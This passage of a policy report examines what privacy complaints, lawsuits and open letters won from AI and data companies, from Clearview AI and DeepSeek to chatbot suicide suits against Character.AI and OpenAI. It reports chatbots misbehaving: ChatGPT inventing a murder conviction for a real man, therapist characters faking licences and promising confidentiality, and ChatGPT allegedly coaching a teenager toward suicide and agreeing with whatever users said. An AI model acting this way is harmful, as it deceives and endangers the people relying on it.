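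The complaints against X came too late to explain why it agreed to stop training its chatbot, Grok, on some Europeans' posts. The DPC went to court over the training in early August 2024, and on 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. noyb filed complaints in eight countries on 12 August, after the DPC had gone to court (Fortune, 2024). In September X made its promise permanent and the DPC ended the court case. The promise covered only those posts, and in April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

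The DPC has since won further changes from X and other companies. In November 2026 X confirmed that it had stopped training on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) attributes this to the DPC and mentions no complaint. On 4 December the regulator announced that several companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages that users' AI agents could read. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) credits "extensive engagement" with the companies and also mentions no complaint.

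In the terms of the fire-alarm theory, the DPC was doing police-patrol oversight. It can question companies before launch, when plans are easy to change, while outsiders usually learn of a plan only when the company announces it. But the DPC didn't name the companies that had made promises about private messages, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether the companies keep those promises.

### False statements by ChatGPT

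The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb has used this rule against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could block the date in answers to certain prompts but could not correct it.

The other complaint concerned a much more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false but included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator on his behalf. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model to stop it producing inaccurate results.

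Such an order would be hard to carry out. A chatbot generates plausible text rather than looking people up in a file that its developer can correct, and it can invent a crime that appears nowhere in its training data. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, a developer can stop the chatbot from giving certain answers but cannot delete individual facts from a trained model.

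The evidence was also weaker than in the sleep-app example, where the group could repeat its test. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* describes failed attempts to get the same story from ChatGPT and four other chatbots. noyb said that other accounts had produced it, but noyb published no proof. Chatbot answers vary between attempts, so the failures don't disprove Holmen's claim, but they do show why a complainant should save the whole conversation.

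By the time noyb announced the complaint, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to search the web, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer, according to Dawn (2025). The complaint therefore cannot have caused that improvement. noyb still pursued the case because it believed the false information remained in the system. Norway's regulator passed the case to the DPC, and noyb's annual report lists it as pending.

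### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI has collected more than 60 billion photos from the internet, by its own count, so that customers can identify a person from a picture. In May 2021 noyb, Privacy International and other groups complained to regulators in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the UK. Fortune (2021) reported that the British and Italian authorities were already looking into the company when the complaints arrived.

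The complaints against Clearview led to more formal action than any of the others. The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities fined the company roughly €100 million in total, several regulators banned it from processing people's data, and the Austrian authority found that the company had broken the law. The coalition had not complained in the Netherlands, so the total overstates what its complaints achieved.

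The orders changed little in practice. Clearview neither paid the EU fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data, according to CyberInsider. The authorities have found no way to collect from a company with no office in the EU. Plaintiffs in the United States could sue Clearview in its home country. The company appealed against its British fine, and in October 2025 a higher tribunal sent that case back to a lower one.

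That month noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI with Austria's public prosecutors. Some privacy violations are crimes under Austrian law, and managers can be prosecuted personally. noyb hopes that Clearview's executives will face arrest if they travel to Europe. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes the complaint as a test of whether criminal law can succeed where fines have not. The prosecutors are not known to have brought charges.

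### Italy's block on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of the app store charts on 27 January 2025. The next day, the consumer organisation Euroconsumers and its Italian member, Altroconsumo, complained to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. Euroconsumers (2025) asked the Garante to urgently impose a temporary restriction on the processing of Italian users' data and to issue warnings or reprimands.

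The Garante sent DeepSeek questions that same day. The two companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in its 30 January announcement, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), and ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The groups had asked for a temporary measure, but the lawyer Adriano D'Ottavio describes the order as definitive in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

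The Garante could move this quickly partly because DeepSeek had no European base, so there was no lead authority to wait for and any national regulator could act alone. National regulators could also act alone against Clearview, but its case shows that a company without European offices or assets has less to lose by ignoring an order.

The complaint plausibly had some influence, because it named the measure that the Garante took two days later. But the Garante sent its questions on the day the complaint arrived, so it may already have been preparing them, and DeepSeek's sudden popularity gave it a reason to act without a complaint. DeepSeek's reply probably mattered too, because the company denied being subject to the law, which left the Garante little to negotiate. Member organisations of Euroconsumers filed similar complaints in Belgium, Spain and Portugal, and Belgium's regulator opened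 an investigation. The Garante is not known to have lifted its order or fined DeepSeek.

### How often complaints end in a fine, and how long they take

On average, 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine, according to noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025). noyb calculated the figure from European Data Protection Board statistics, counting both complaints and investigations the authorities opened themselves. The share ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia, and was 0.26% in Ireland.

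This figure doesn't measure how often well-prepared complaints succeed, because the cases include unfounded complaints, a single fine can cover many complaints, and a case from 2023 may lead to a fine years later. noyb also contrasts the 378 fines that Spain's authority issued in 2022, when it received 15,128 complaints, with the country's 3.7 million speeding tickets. The comparison is weak because the police issue a ticket after recording an offence, while a complaint is only an allegation.

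Regulators answer that fines are only one of their tools, since they can also issue reprimands, order changes or ban a practice. EDPB (2023), which predates noyb's figure, states that authorities use their powers "whenever appropriate". The EU's highest court confirmed in *Case C-768/21* (2024) that authorities have discretion over fines, within limits. noyb counters with its own survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% of whom said a fine would make their company's decision makers more inclined to comply. The survey measured opinions, not what companies did after a fine.

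noyb also claims credit for almost 40% of the money, or €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that authorities imposed from 2018 to 2023. Two cases against Meta account for nearly €1.6 billion of its share. The 40% therefore depends almost entirely on one company, and says little about how an ordinary complaint fares. Companies have not yet paid many of the fines because their appeals are pending.

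noyb's evidence of delay comes from its own files. Its *5 Years of the GDPR* (May 2023) reported that 85.9% of its more than 800 cases were undecided and that over 58% had waited more than 18 months. Authorities had made a legal finding in only 3.9%. By October 2026, noyb listed 408 of its 890 cases (46%) as pending, so the backlog has shrunk, though the closed cases include some that noyb withdrew. Some complaints took years to decide, including one from 2020 that led Norway to fine Microsoft's advertising company Xandr €8.5 million in October 2026.

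### Why privacy law does not reach dangerous capabilities

All of these complaints concerned information about identifiable people. Training data contain people's posts and photos, so a developer needs a legal basis to use them. Holmen is a real person, so the accuracy rule could apply to ChatGPT's story about him. Under Article 77, a complaint has to concern the complainant's own data.

Suppose a new AI model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Someone whose posts were used to train it could complain to a data protection authority. The authority would examine whether the developer was entitled to use the posts, not whether the model could cause a blackout. The developer could remove the posts and retrain the model, but the new version would probably be just as good at attacking the grid. A model trained only on lawfully obtained data could be equally dangerous,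 and nobody would have grounds for a privacy complaint about its training.

A privacy order might still keep a dangerous model off the market, since a regulator can act against a whole service, as in the DeepSeek order. But this protection would be incidental, and the authority would have little reason to maintain the order once the developer had fixed the data problem. The EU deals with severe risks from general-purpose models in a separate law, the AI Act.

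Complainants may soon have less power over training data too. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states backed a change to the GDPR. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the change would generally presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. People could still object in specific cases. The European Parliament has yet to agree to the change, which would weaken the main argument in noyb's complaints against Meta. It would affect Holmen's complaint less, because that complaint relies on the accuracy rule.

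## What have lawsuits and public letters won without a regulator?

Lawsuits by civil society groups have barred most private companies in the United States from using Clearview AI's face database and changed how advertisers can target housing and job ads on Facebook. They also helped end the use of three government algorithms in the Netherlands and the UK. Public letters have won less. Companies backed down over Instagram for children and over police use of facial recognition, but in both cases legislators, journalists or protesters were also pressing them.

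### What a lawsuit adds, and what it costs

EPIC failed to make the FTC enforce its own order against Google because the agency was free to decline. A judge, however, has to rule if the group suing has standing and the law includes a private right of action, unless the parties settle first. A private right of action lets people or groups outside government sue to enforce a law.

A lawsuit can also produce evidence that outsiders would otherwise never see. In US civil cases, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath, a stage called discovery. Outside auditors of AI systems have no such power. They also have no legal protection if a company retaliates, as Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) report in *AI auditing*. But many lawsuits settle before discovery has gone far, and courts often let companies keep the documents confidential.

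Plaintiffs who settle can usually enforce the terms themselves. The groups that settled with Clearview can go straight back to the judge, and Clearview has given up the right to argue that they lack standing.

Suing can be expensive. In the UK, the losing side normally pays the winner's lawyers as well as its own. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old who challenged the country's exam-grading algorithm, used GoFundMe to raise money in case he had to pay the exam regulator's legal fees, and passed his first target of £15,000. The Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings public interest cases, raised £60,000 for six other students (Mallinder, 2020, *A-Level Students Launch Legal Challenge Against Ofqual*). American plaintiffs usually pay only their own lawyers, but the company may countersue, as Clearview did. Plaintiffs who settle normally give up the right to sue over the same conduct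 again.

### Clearview's settlement in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to notify people and get their written consent before collecting identifiers such as fingerprints or faceprints, the measurements that software uses to recognise a face. It also lets people sue over violations. In May 2020, four months after the New York Times exposed Clearview's business, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Illinois branch and four local groups sued the company in Chicago. The ACLU wanted Clearview to delete the faceprints it had taken from Illinois residents without consent and to stop taking new ones.

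According to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in a university database of AI lawsuits, Clearview argued that BIPA did not cover photographs or conduct outside Illinois, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected its work. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, and the parties settled in May 2022, almost two years after the case began.

In the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide injunction against giving private companies or individuals access to its database. The only exceptions are uses that BIPA exempts or that follow its consent rules. Clearview also agreed to deny Illinois government agencies, including the police, access for five years. It paid $250,000 towards the groups' legal fees and admitted no wrongdoing.

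The nationwide ban went beyond the groups' original demands, but they got much less on the demands themselves. Clearview promised to delete its old faceprints, but the groups accepted in writing that it would re-create them, or had already done so, under an exemption in BIPA. Illinois residents who want to block searches for their face have to send Clearview a photo of it. The agreement also describes Clearview as having already ended private access, so the ban made a change the company had already made legally binding.

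The settlement left Clearview free to work with federal agencies and with the police in every state except Illinois. The trade magazine Security Management headlined its article *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business*. The Illinois ban ends in May 2027, and Clearview can then sell to the state's police again. The groups promised not to sue, and they can ask the court to modify that promise only if a new law restricts such sales.

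Even so, the groups got more practical control over Clearview than European regulators got from fines it hasn't paid, because an American judge can punish the company for breaking an injunction.

### Housing and job ads on Facebook

Facebook used to let advertisers choose who saw their ads by sex, age, postcode and hundreds of interests, some closely associated with race. A landlord could hide a flat from families with children, and an employer could hide a vacancy from older workers. Between 2016 and 2018, civil rights groups, a trade union and individual users brought five legal actions over this. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three local housing groups filed one of them in federal court in New York in March 2018.

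All five settled in March 2019. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) lists the changes. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit had to use a separate portal, where they could not target by sex, age or postcode, and any area they targeted had to have a radius of at least 15 miles. Facebook also had to remove targeting options that appeared to relate to race, religion, disability and other protected characteristics. Its "Lookalike Audience" tool, which finds users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, could no longer use sex, age or postcode for these ads.

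The plaintiffs also won a right to test the ad platform themselves and to meet Facebook regularly about its progress. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public interest groups, but the monitoring period ran only through 2022, according to Eggerton (2019). The housing groups' lawyers at ECBAWM (2019) announced that the groups received $2.45 million. MarketBeat (2019) reports that Facebook paid about $5 million in total and that negotiations took 18 months.

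The plaintiffs can claim much of the credit for these terms, because Facebook adopted them in a contract with the plaintiffs, but regulators also played a part. Two of the five actions were charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The US housing department also had its own complaint pending against Facebook when the settlement became public, and it brought formal charges nine days later. The ACLU (2019) noted that the settlement would already address many of the practices in those charges.

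The settlement restricted how advertisers could target ads, but left Facebook's software to decide which eligible users saw each one. In 2019 the computer scientists Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues reported that this software could show job and housing ads to audiences skewed by race and sex even when the advertiser had targeted everyone. The plaintiffs had anticipated this problem, since the settlement required Facebook to study it, though not to fix it. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta and settled with it over both targeting and delivery. Meta agreed to drop the tool that had replaced Lookalike Audience for these ads, and to build a system that would reduce the skew in who saw housing ads, which the private lawsuits had not won.

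### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", was a tool the Dutch government used to look for welfare and tax fraud. The social affairs ministry linked records on work, housing, debts, benefits and much else from bodies such as the tax office, benefits agencies and town councils. A risk model gave each person points for every warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. If the total passed a threshold, officials examined the case and could file a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating without telling them.

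A Dutch coalition began campaigning against SyRI in 2016, according to *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* (Blokker, 2026). The coalition made a freedom-of-information request, recruited two well-known writers to argue its case in the media, and went to court in March 2018. A trade union joined the case, and the UN's expert on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, sent the judges a supporting brief.

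The Hague District Court ruled in February 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with privacy, but they objected that nobody could check how the government did it. The law did not explain the warning signs or how officials had validated the model, and no independent body reviewed a project before it began. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, which created a risk of bias against poor people and immigrants, and the secrecy made it impossible to tell whether the safeguards were enough.

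The case shows another way for outsiders to deal with missing evidence. The judges refused to order disclosure of the risk models, and the coalition never saw them. The coalition still won because human rights law requires a government to justify intruding on private life, and this government could not prove that a secret system was proportionate. A group suing a company would usually have to prove its own case.

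The ruling made the SyRI provisions non-binding on the successful claimants and the people they represented. The judges rejected the other demands, including a demand to destroy the data already collected, and found that three of the claimants could not bring the case. Official minutes released by the Dutch central government (Rijksoverheid, 2022) record a decision to end a SyRI development project because of the ruling. Few of the changes in earlier cases can be traced so directly to their cause.

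Similar profiling continued under other arrangements. *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, used government documents to show that agencies were still combining data on residents of dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. One warning sign was being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. The minister responsible ordered an external review in response.

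The review found too few safeguards against discrimination. In November 2024 a later minister told parliament that no neighbourhood projects were running and none would start while officials worked on the recommendations. His letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024), describes a suspension, so the projects could return.

Campaigners also called a newer data-sharing law, which took effect in March 2025, a "Super SyRI". The comparison is only partly fair, because the law covers four existing partnerships in care and security and mainly concerns organised crime and money laundering, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). But Blokker thinks some newer Dutch policies may be even more invasive than SyRI, and Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human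 Rights; Netherlands 2025* still calls protection against such models inadequate.

### Britain's visa and grading algorithms

Two British cases ended within weeks, without a court ruling on the algorithm in either. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green. According to Monckton Chambers, whose barristers represented the challengers, people of "suspect" nationalities got higher risk scores, and officials then examined their applications more sceptically and refused them more often. The scores could reinforce themselves, because more refusals for a nationality raised its future risk score.

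The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the Home Office's immigration "streaming tool" in June 2020 with Foxglove, a nonprofit that brings legal cases over technology. They argued that the tool was irrational and broke the Equality Act, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains. On 3 August the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool while it redesigned the process.

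The lawsuit very probably caused the Home Office to withdraw its tool for sorting applicants, since the government announced the withdrawal in a letter to the challengers' lawyers. Campaigners quoted by EIN, an immigration law information service, called this "the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system", but that overstates the legal result. There was no judgment, so the case set no precedent against sorting applicants by nationality, and HuffPost UK reported that the Home Office still rejected the claim of racial discrimination. In the letter, the government promised a redesign and new impact assessments, but the Home Office remained free to build another sorting tool.

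The grading dispute moved even faster. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel the 2020 school-leaving exams, so Ofqual, England's exam regulator, adjusted teachers' predicted grades with a statistical model based partly on each school's past results. The model lowered about 40% of grades. It marked down strong students at schools with weak records, but kept teachers' predictions for groups of five or fewer students, which favoured private schools with small classes. These details come from Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual’s exam algorithm*.

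With help from Foxglove, Parfitt-Ford threatened to sue. On 17 August, four days after students got their results, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' predictions. *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020), an announcement by the barristers' chambers Cornerstone Barristers, linked the reversal to the imminent lawsuit. But about 250,000 people had also signed a petition, and Scotland had dropped a similar system the week before. Foxglove's own *We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!* credits "judicial review threats, mass petitions and national disgust". Because all of this happened within a few days, it is hard to estimate how much the legal threat contributed.

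The grading algorithm was not reused. Teachers set the grades again in 2021, and exams returned in 2022. But dropping the algorithm inflated grades, because teachers had been generous. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third.

### Instagram for children

A public letter has none of a lawsuit's powers, so a company will comply only if it thinks refusing would do it more harm than complying. In March 2021 the press reported that Facebook, as Meta was then called, was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13. In April a coalition led by the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, one of the groups behind the YouTube complaint, asked Mark Zuckerberg in a letter to cancel it. In May, 44 attorneys general made the same request.

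Facebook kept working on the app for more than four months after that. In mid-September, the Wall Street Journal began publishing leaked company research, including a finding that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Facebook paused the project on 27 September, three days before a Senate hearing on the subject.

The leak and the hearing explain the timing better than the letter does. The letter still mattered because it had already turned a general worry about children and social media into one specific demand that officials could repeat. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, continued to defend the idea and called the decision a pause. Meta is not known to have launched the app in the five years since, so its voluntary promise has so far matched the length of Clearview's five-year ban in Illinois.

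### The six-month pause

In late March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to halt new GPT models. The same week, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and it asked governments to impose one if the developers refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

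No leading developer announced a pause. In May 2023 Google said it was training Gemini, its next flagship model. Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, that July and released its first chatbot in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, and OpenAI did not present its schedule as a response to it.

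The letter failed to win its central demand, but it drew attention to extreme risks from AI, which governments discussed at a summit in Britain that November. Its influence on that debate is hard to separate from the effects of ChatGPT and of later warnings.

### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020 three large technology companies limited their facial recognition business within four days. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon began a one-year ban on police use of its Rekognition software. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use.

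Critics had been asking for this for two years. The 2018 Gender Shades research had found that commercial software, including IBM's and Microsoft's, misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp (2020) point out in *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* that the researcher Joy Buolamwini could show this only because the companies let outsiders use their products, while leading vendors of hiring software gave no such access. Later research found similar errors in Amazon's Rekognition, and the ACLU reported that it had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots.

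Civil rights groups, Amazon employees and some of its investors wrote to the company in 2018 asking it to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Amazon refused. At its 2019 shareholder meeting, a proposal to ban sales to governments won 2.4% of the vote, while about 27% supported an independent study of the risks. The situation changed in 2020 after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May. Mass protests followed, and members of Congress introduced a police reform bill that included limits on facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, saying it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules.

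Research and letters therefore did not produce the decision on their own, but they probably determined what it was, because companies looking for a response to the protests already had a well-documented demand. Researchers have tried to measure how much the published error rates mattered by themselves.

The limits also cost the companies little. IBM reportedly earned little from facial recognition, Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to US police at the time, and one of Amazon's best-known police customers, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had been paying about $7 a month. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, but Congress did not pass the national law, and Clearview continued to supply the police. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included face matching, and said this was consistent with its 2020 promise.

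### When do letters work?

One explanation for these results is that letters work when the demand is narrow, the product is not yet earning much, and regulators or legislators are already threatening to act. The main cases fit this explanation fairly well.

| Demand | Scope | Revenue at stake | Official pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel Instagram for children, 2021 | One unreleased app | None yet | 44 attorneys general and a Senate hearing | Paused |
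| Stop selling face recognition to police, 2018–19 | One kind of customer | Very little | Hearings and a few city bans | Amazon refused |
| The same demand, June 2020 | One kind of customer | Very little | A bill in Congress, amid mass protests | Three companies set limits |
| Pause training beyond GPT-4, 2023 | Every leading developer's next model | Core business | No serious move to impose a pause | No pause |
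| Suspend ads based on Meta's AI chats, 2025 | One use of data | Part of Meta's main business | No public reply from the FTC | Meta went ahead |

The police cases are the most informative. Amazon received much the same demand in 2018 and in 2020. Both times the demand was narrow and put little revenue at risk, so those features alone were not enough to make Amazon agree. Official pressure had grown by 2020, but so had public anger, and their effects are hard to separate because the protests also drove the pressure from Congress.

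Some smaller cases suggest that official pressure is not always necessary. No regulator forced FaceApp to drop its "hot" filter or OpenAI to withdraw its searchable chats, but both features were minor. Official pressure seems to matter more when a company has to give up more.

The explanation also leaves out competition. Facebook could shelve Instagram for children without losing its existing users to a rival. An AI developer that paused alone in 2023 would have fallen behind the others, and had no way to check whether they had paused too. Even a developer that agreed with the letter therefore had a reason to keep training. Neither a smaller demand nor a less profitable product would have removed that reason. A law or agreement binding all the developers could have, but the signatories had no power to create one.

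## What happened after complaints about chatbots and AI-made images?

After families sued over the deaths of teenagers, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s and OpenAI gave parents some control over their children's accounts. xAI restricted its chatbot, Grok, after an international outcry over sexualised pictures of real people. The companies announced these changes without a court order. They still deny legal responsibility, and no US court is known to have made a final ruling on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

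Most of the chatbot plaintiffs are users who were harmed or relatives of people who died, so they rarely face the problems with legal standing that advocacy groups do. Nonprofits have mainly represented these plaintiffs and filed complaints with regulators. The table lists each step with the changes that followed, some of which had other causes.

| Complaint or official action | Change that followed | Reason the company gave |
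|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | Crisis-line pop-up and stricter settings for minors | Ongoing safety work |
| June 2025: groups complain about therapist bots | None known | None |
| August 2025: the Raine family sues OpenAI | Parental controls in September, age estimates in January 2026 | Recent cases of users in crisis |
| September 2025: the FTC questions seven companies | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s in November | News reports and regulators' questions |
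| November 2025: seven more suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT loses the GPT-4o model in February 2026 | Few people still chose it |
| January 2026: outcry and inquiries over Grok | Limits on editing pictures of real people | "Zero tolerance" for sexual abuse, and local laws |
| June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI | None known | None |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on the app. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. Her lawyers came from a law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, and a nonprofit, the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law).

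On the day of the lawsuit, Character.AI described a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line, and promised to reduce the sensitive material minors see. It presented these measures as part of six months of safety work and said the pop-up was already in place, so the lawsuit can't have caused all of them. In December 2024, days after two Texas families also sued the company, it announced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers.

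The biggest change came on 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, when Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter. By then several families had sued, the FTC had demanded information, and two senators had just introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Any of these could have prompted the decision. The company also risked losing only a small share of its users, since by its own account less than 10% were minors.

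Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five cases against companion platforms. The companies did not publish the terms of the Garcia settlement, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires any change to the app. The settlement also ended the case before a jury could decide whether the app's design had contributed to Setzer's death.

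In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it planned to close the platform if nobody made a workable offer. The lawsuits may well have contributed, but the company didn't separate their effect from that of its other problems. Disney agreed to buy some of the assets for $20 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026).

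Character.AI's bankruptcy has created a new dispute over users' conversations. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a $10 million offer for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on any sale of user data. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

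### Bots posing as therapists

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, led a complaint about therapist characters on Character.AI and on Meta's AI Studio, a tool for creating chatbots. According to the federation's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies*, some characters had impersonated licensed therapists, made up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. The federation and 22 other groups sent the complaint to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states and Washington, D.C.

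Sending the complaint to the licensing boards was a clever choice because they can consider the simpler question of whether someone is practising without a licence. The FTC would have to consider whether a bot's claims misled a reasonable consumer. The evidence was also easy to collect, since anyone could open the app and ask a character for its credentials.

Character.AI already put warnings on characters described as therapists or doctors, telling users not to rely on them for professional advice. These warnings weaken a deception claim, but a character contradicts them if it insists it is licensed when a user asks.

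In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating the same two products over much the same conduct, including invented qualifications and promises of privacy. The overlap makes it plausible that the complaint influenced him. Illinois banned AI therapy that month, but its legislature had passed the bill before the groups complained. The groups wanted immediate investigations, enforcement and official guidance. The FTC is not known to have brought a case over the therapist characters.

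### The Raine case and parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and coached him towards suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against OpenAI.

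The parents' claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The parents also sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

OpenAI published a blog post the same day, referring to recent "heartbreaking" cases. It admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said parental controls were coming. A week later it promised them within a month, and it launched them on 29 September. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and get an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages so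 it could apply stricter settings to probable minors.

A copy of Wikipedia's entry *Raine v. OpenAI* describes OpenAI's safety improvements as a response to the lawsuit. The timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up the launch of parental controls, though OpenAI had presumably begun planning them before it announced them on the day the family sued.

The controls also fall short of what the parents asked the court to order: mandatory age verification, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI introduced age estimates instead of verifying everyone's age. No court has appointed a monitor, so outsiders have to test the safeguards themselves. Brinsa describes a test in which two of four linked parents received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. This shows that the alerts can fail, though four accounts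 are far too few to estimate how often.

### The FTC's chatbot study

On 11 September 2025, sixteen days after the Raines sued, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from them and protect children. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

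FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in June 2026 that the agency's study of the chatbot industry could give legislators better evidence than anecdotes and high-profile cases. *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that the study would also guide the agency's enforcement, though Ferguson signalled a cautious approach. Nearly fifteen months after issuing the orders for the study, the FTC is not known to have published its findings. The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), but in a separate investigation.

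### Seven suits and one long queue

On 6 November 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned people aged 17 to 48 who had died by suicide. The plaintiffs in the other three had survived what they described as delusions or severe psychological harm. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the parents of one victim, 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, blame the switch to the GPT-4o model.

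The lawyers argued that ChatGPT's design had made users dependent because it remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy and tended to agree with whatever people said. They asked for coordination, in which one judge handles the preliminary stages of related cases, because the suits concerned the same product and raised the same legal questions.

OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, but the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused twelve cases until a coordination judge took over and barred the parties from filing discovery motions in the meantime. Coordination should prevent contradictory rulings, but a family that sued early may have to wait for others to catch up. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*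 (2026) notes that the eight cases in the original request, including Raine, involved five deaths, including those of two minors.

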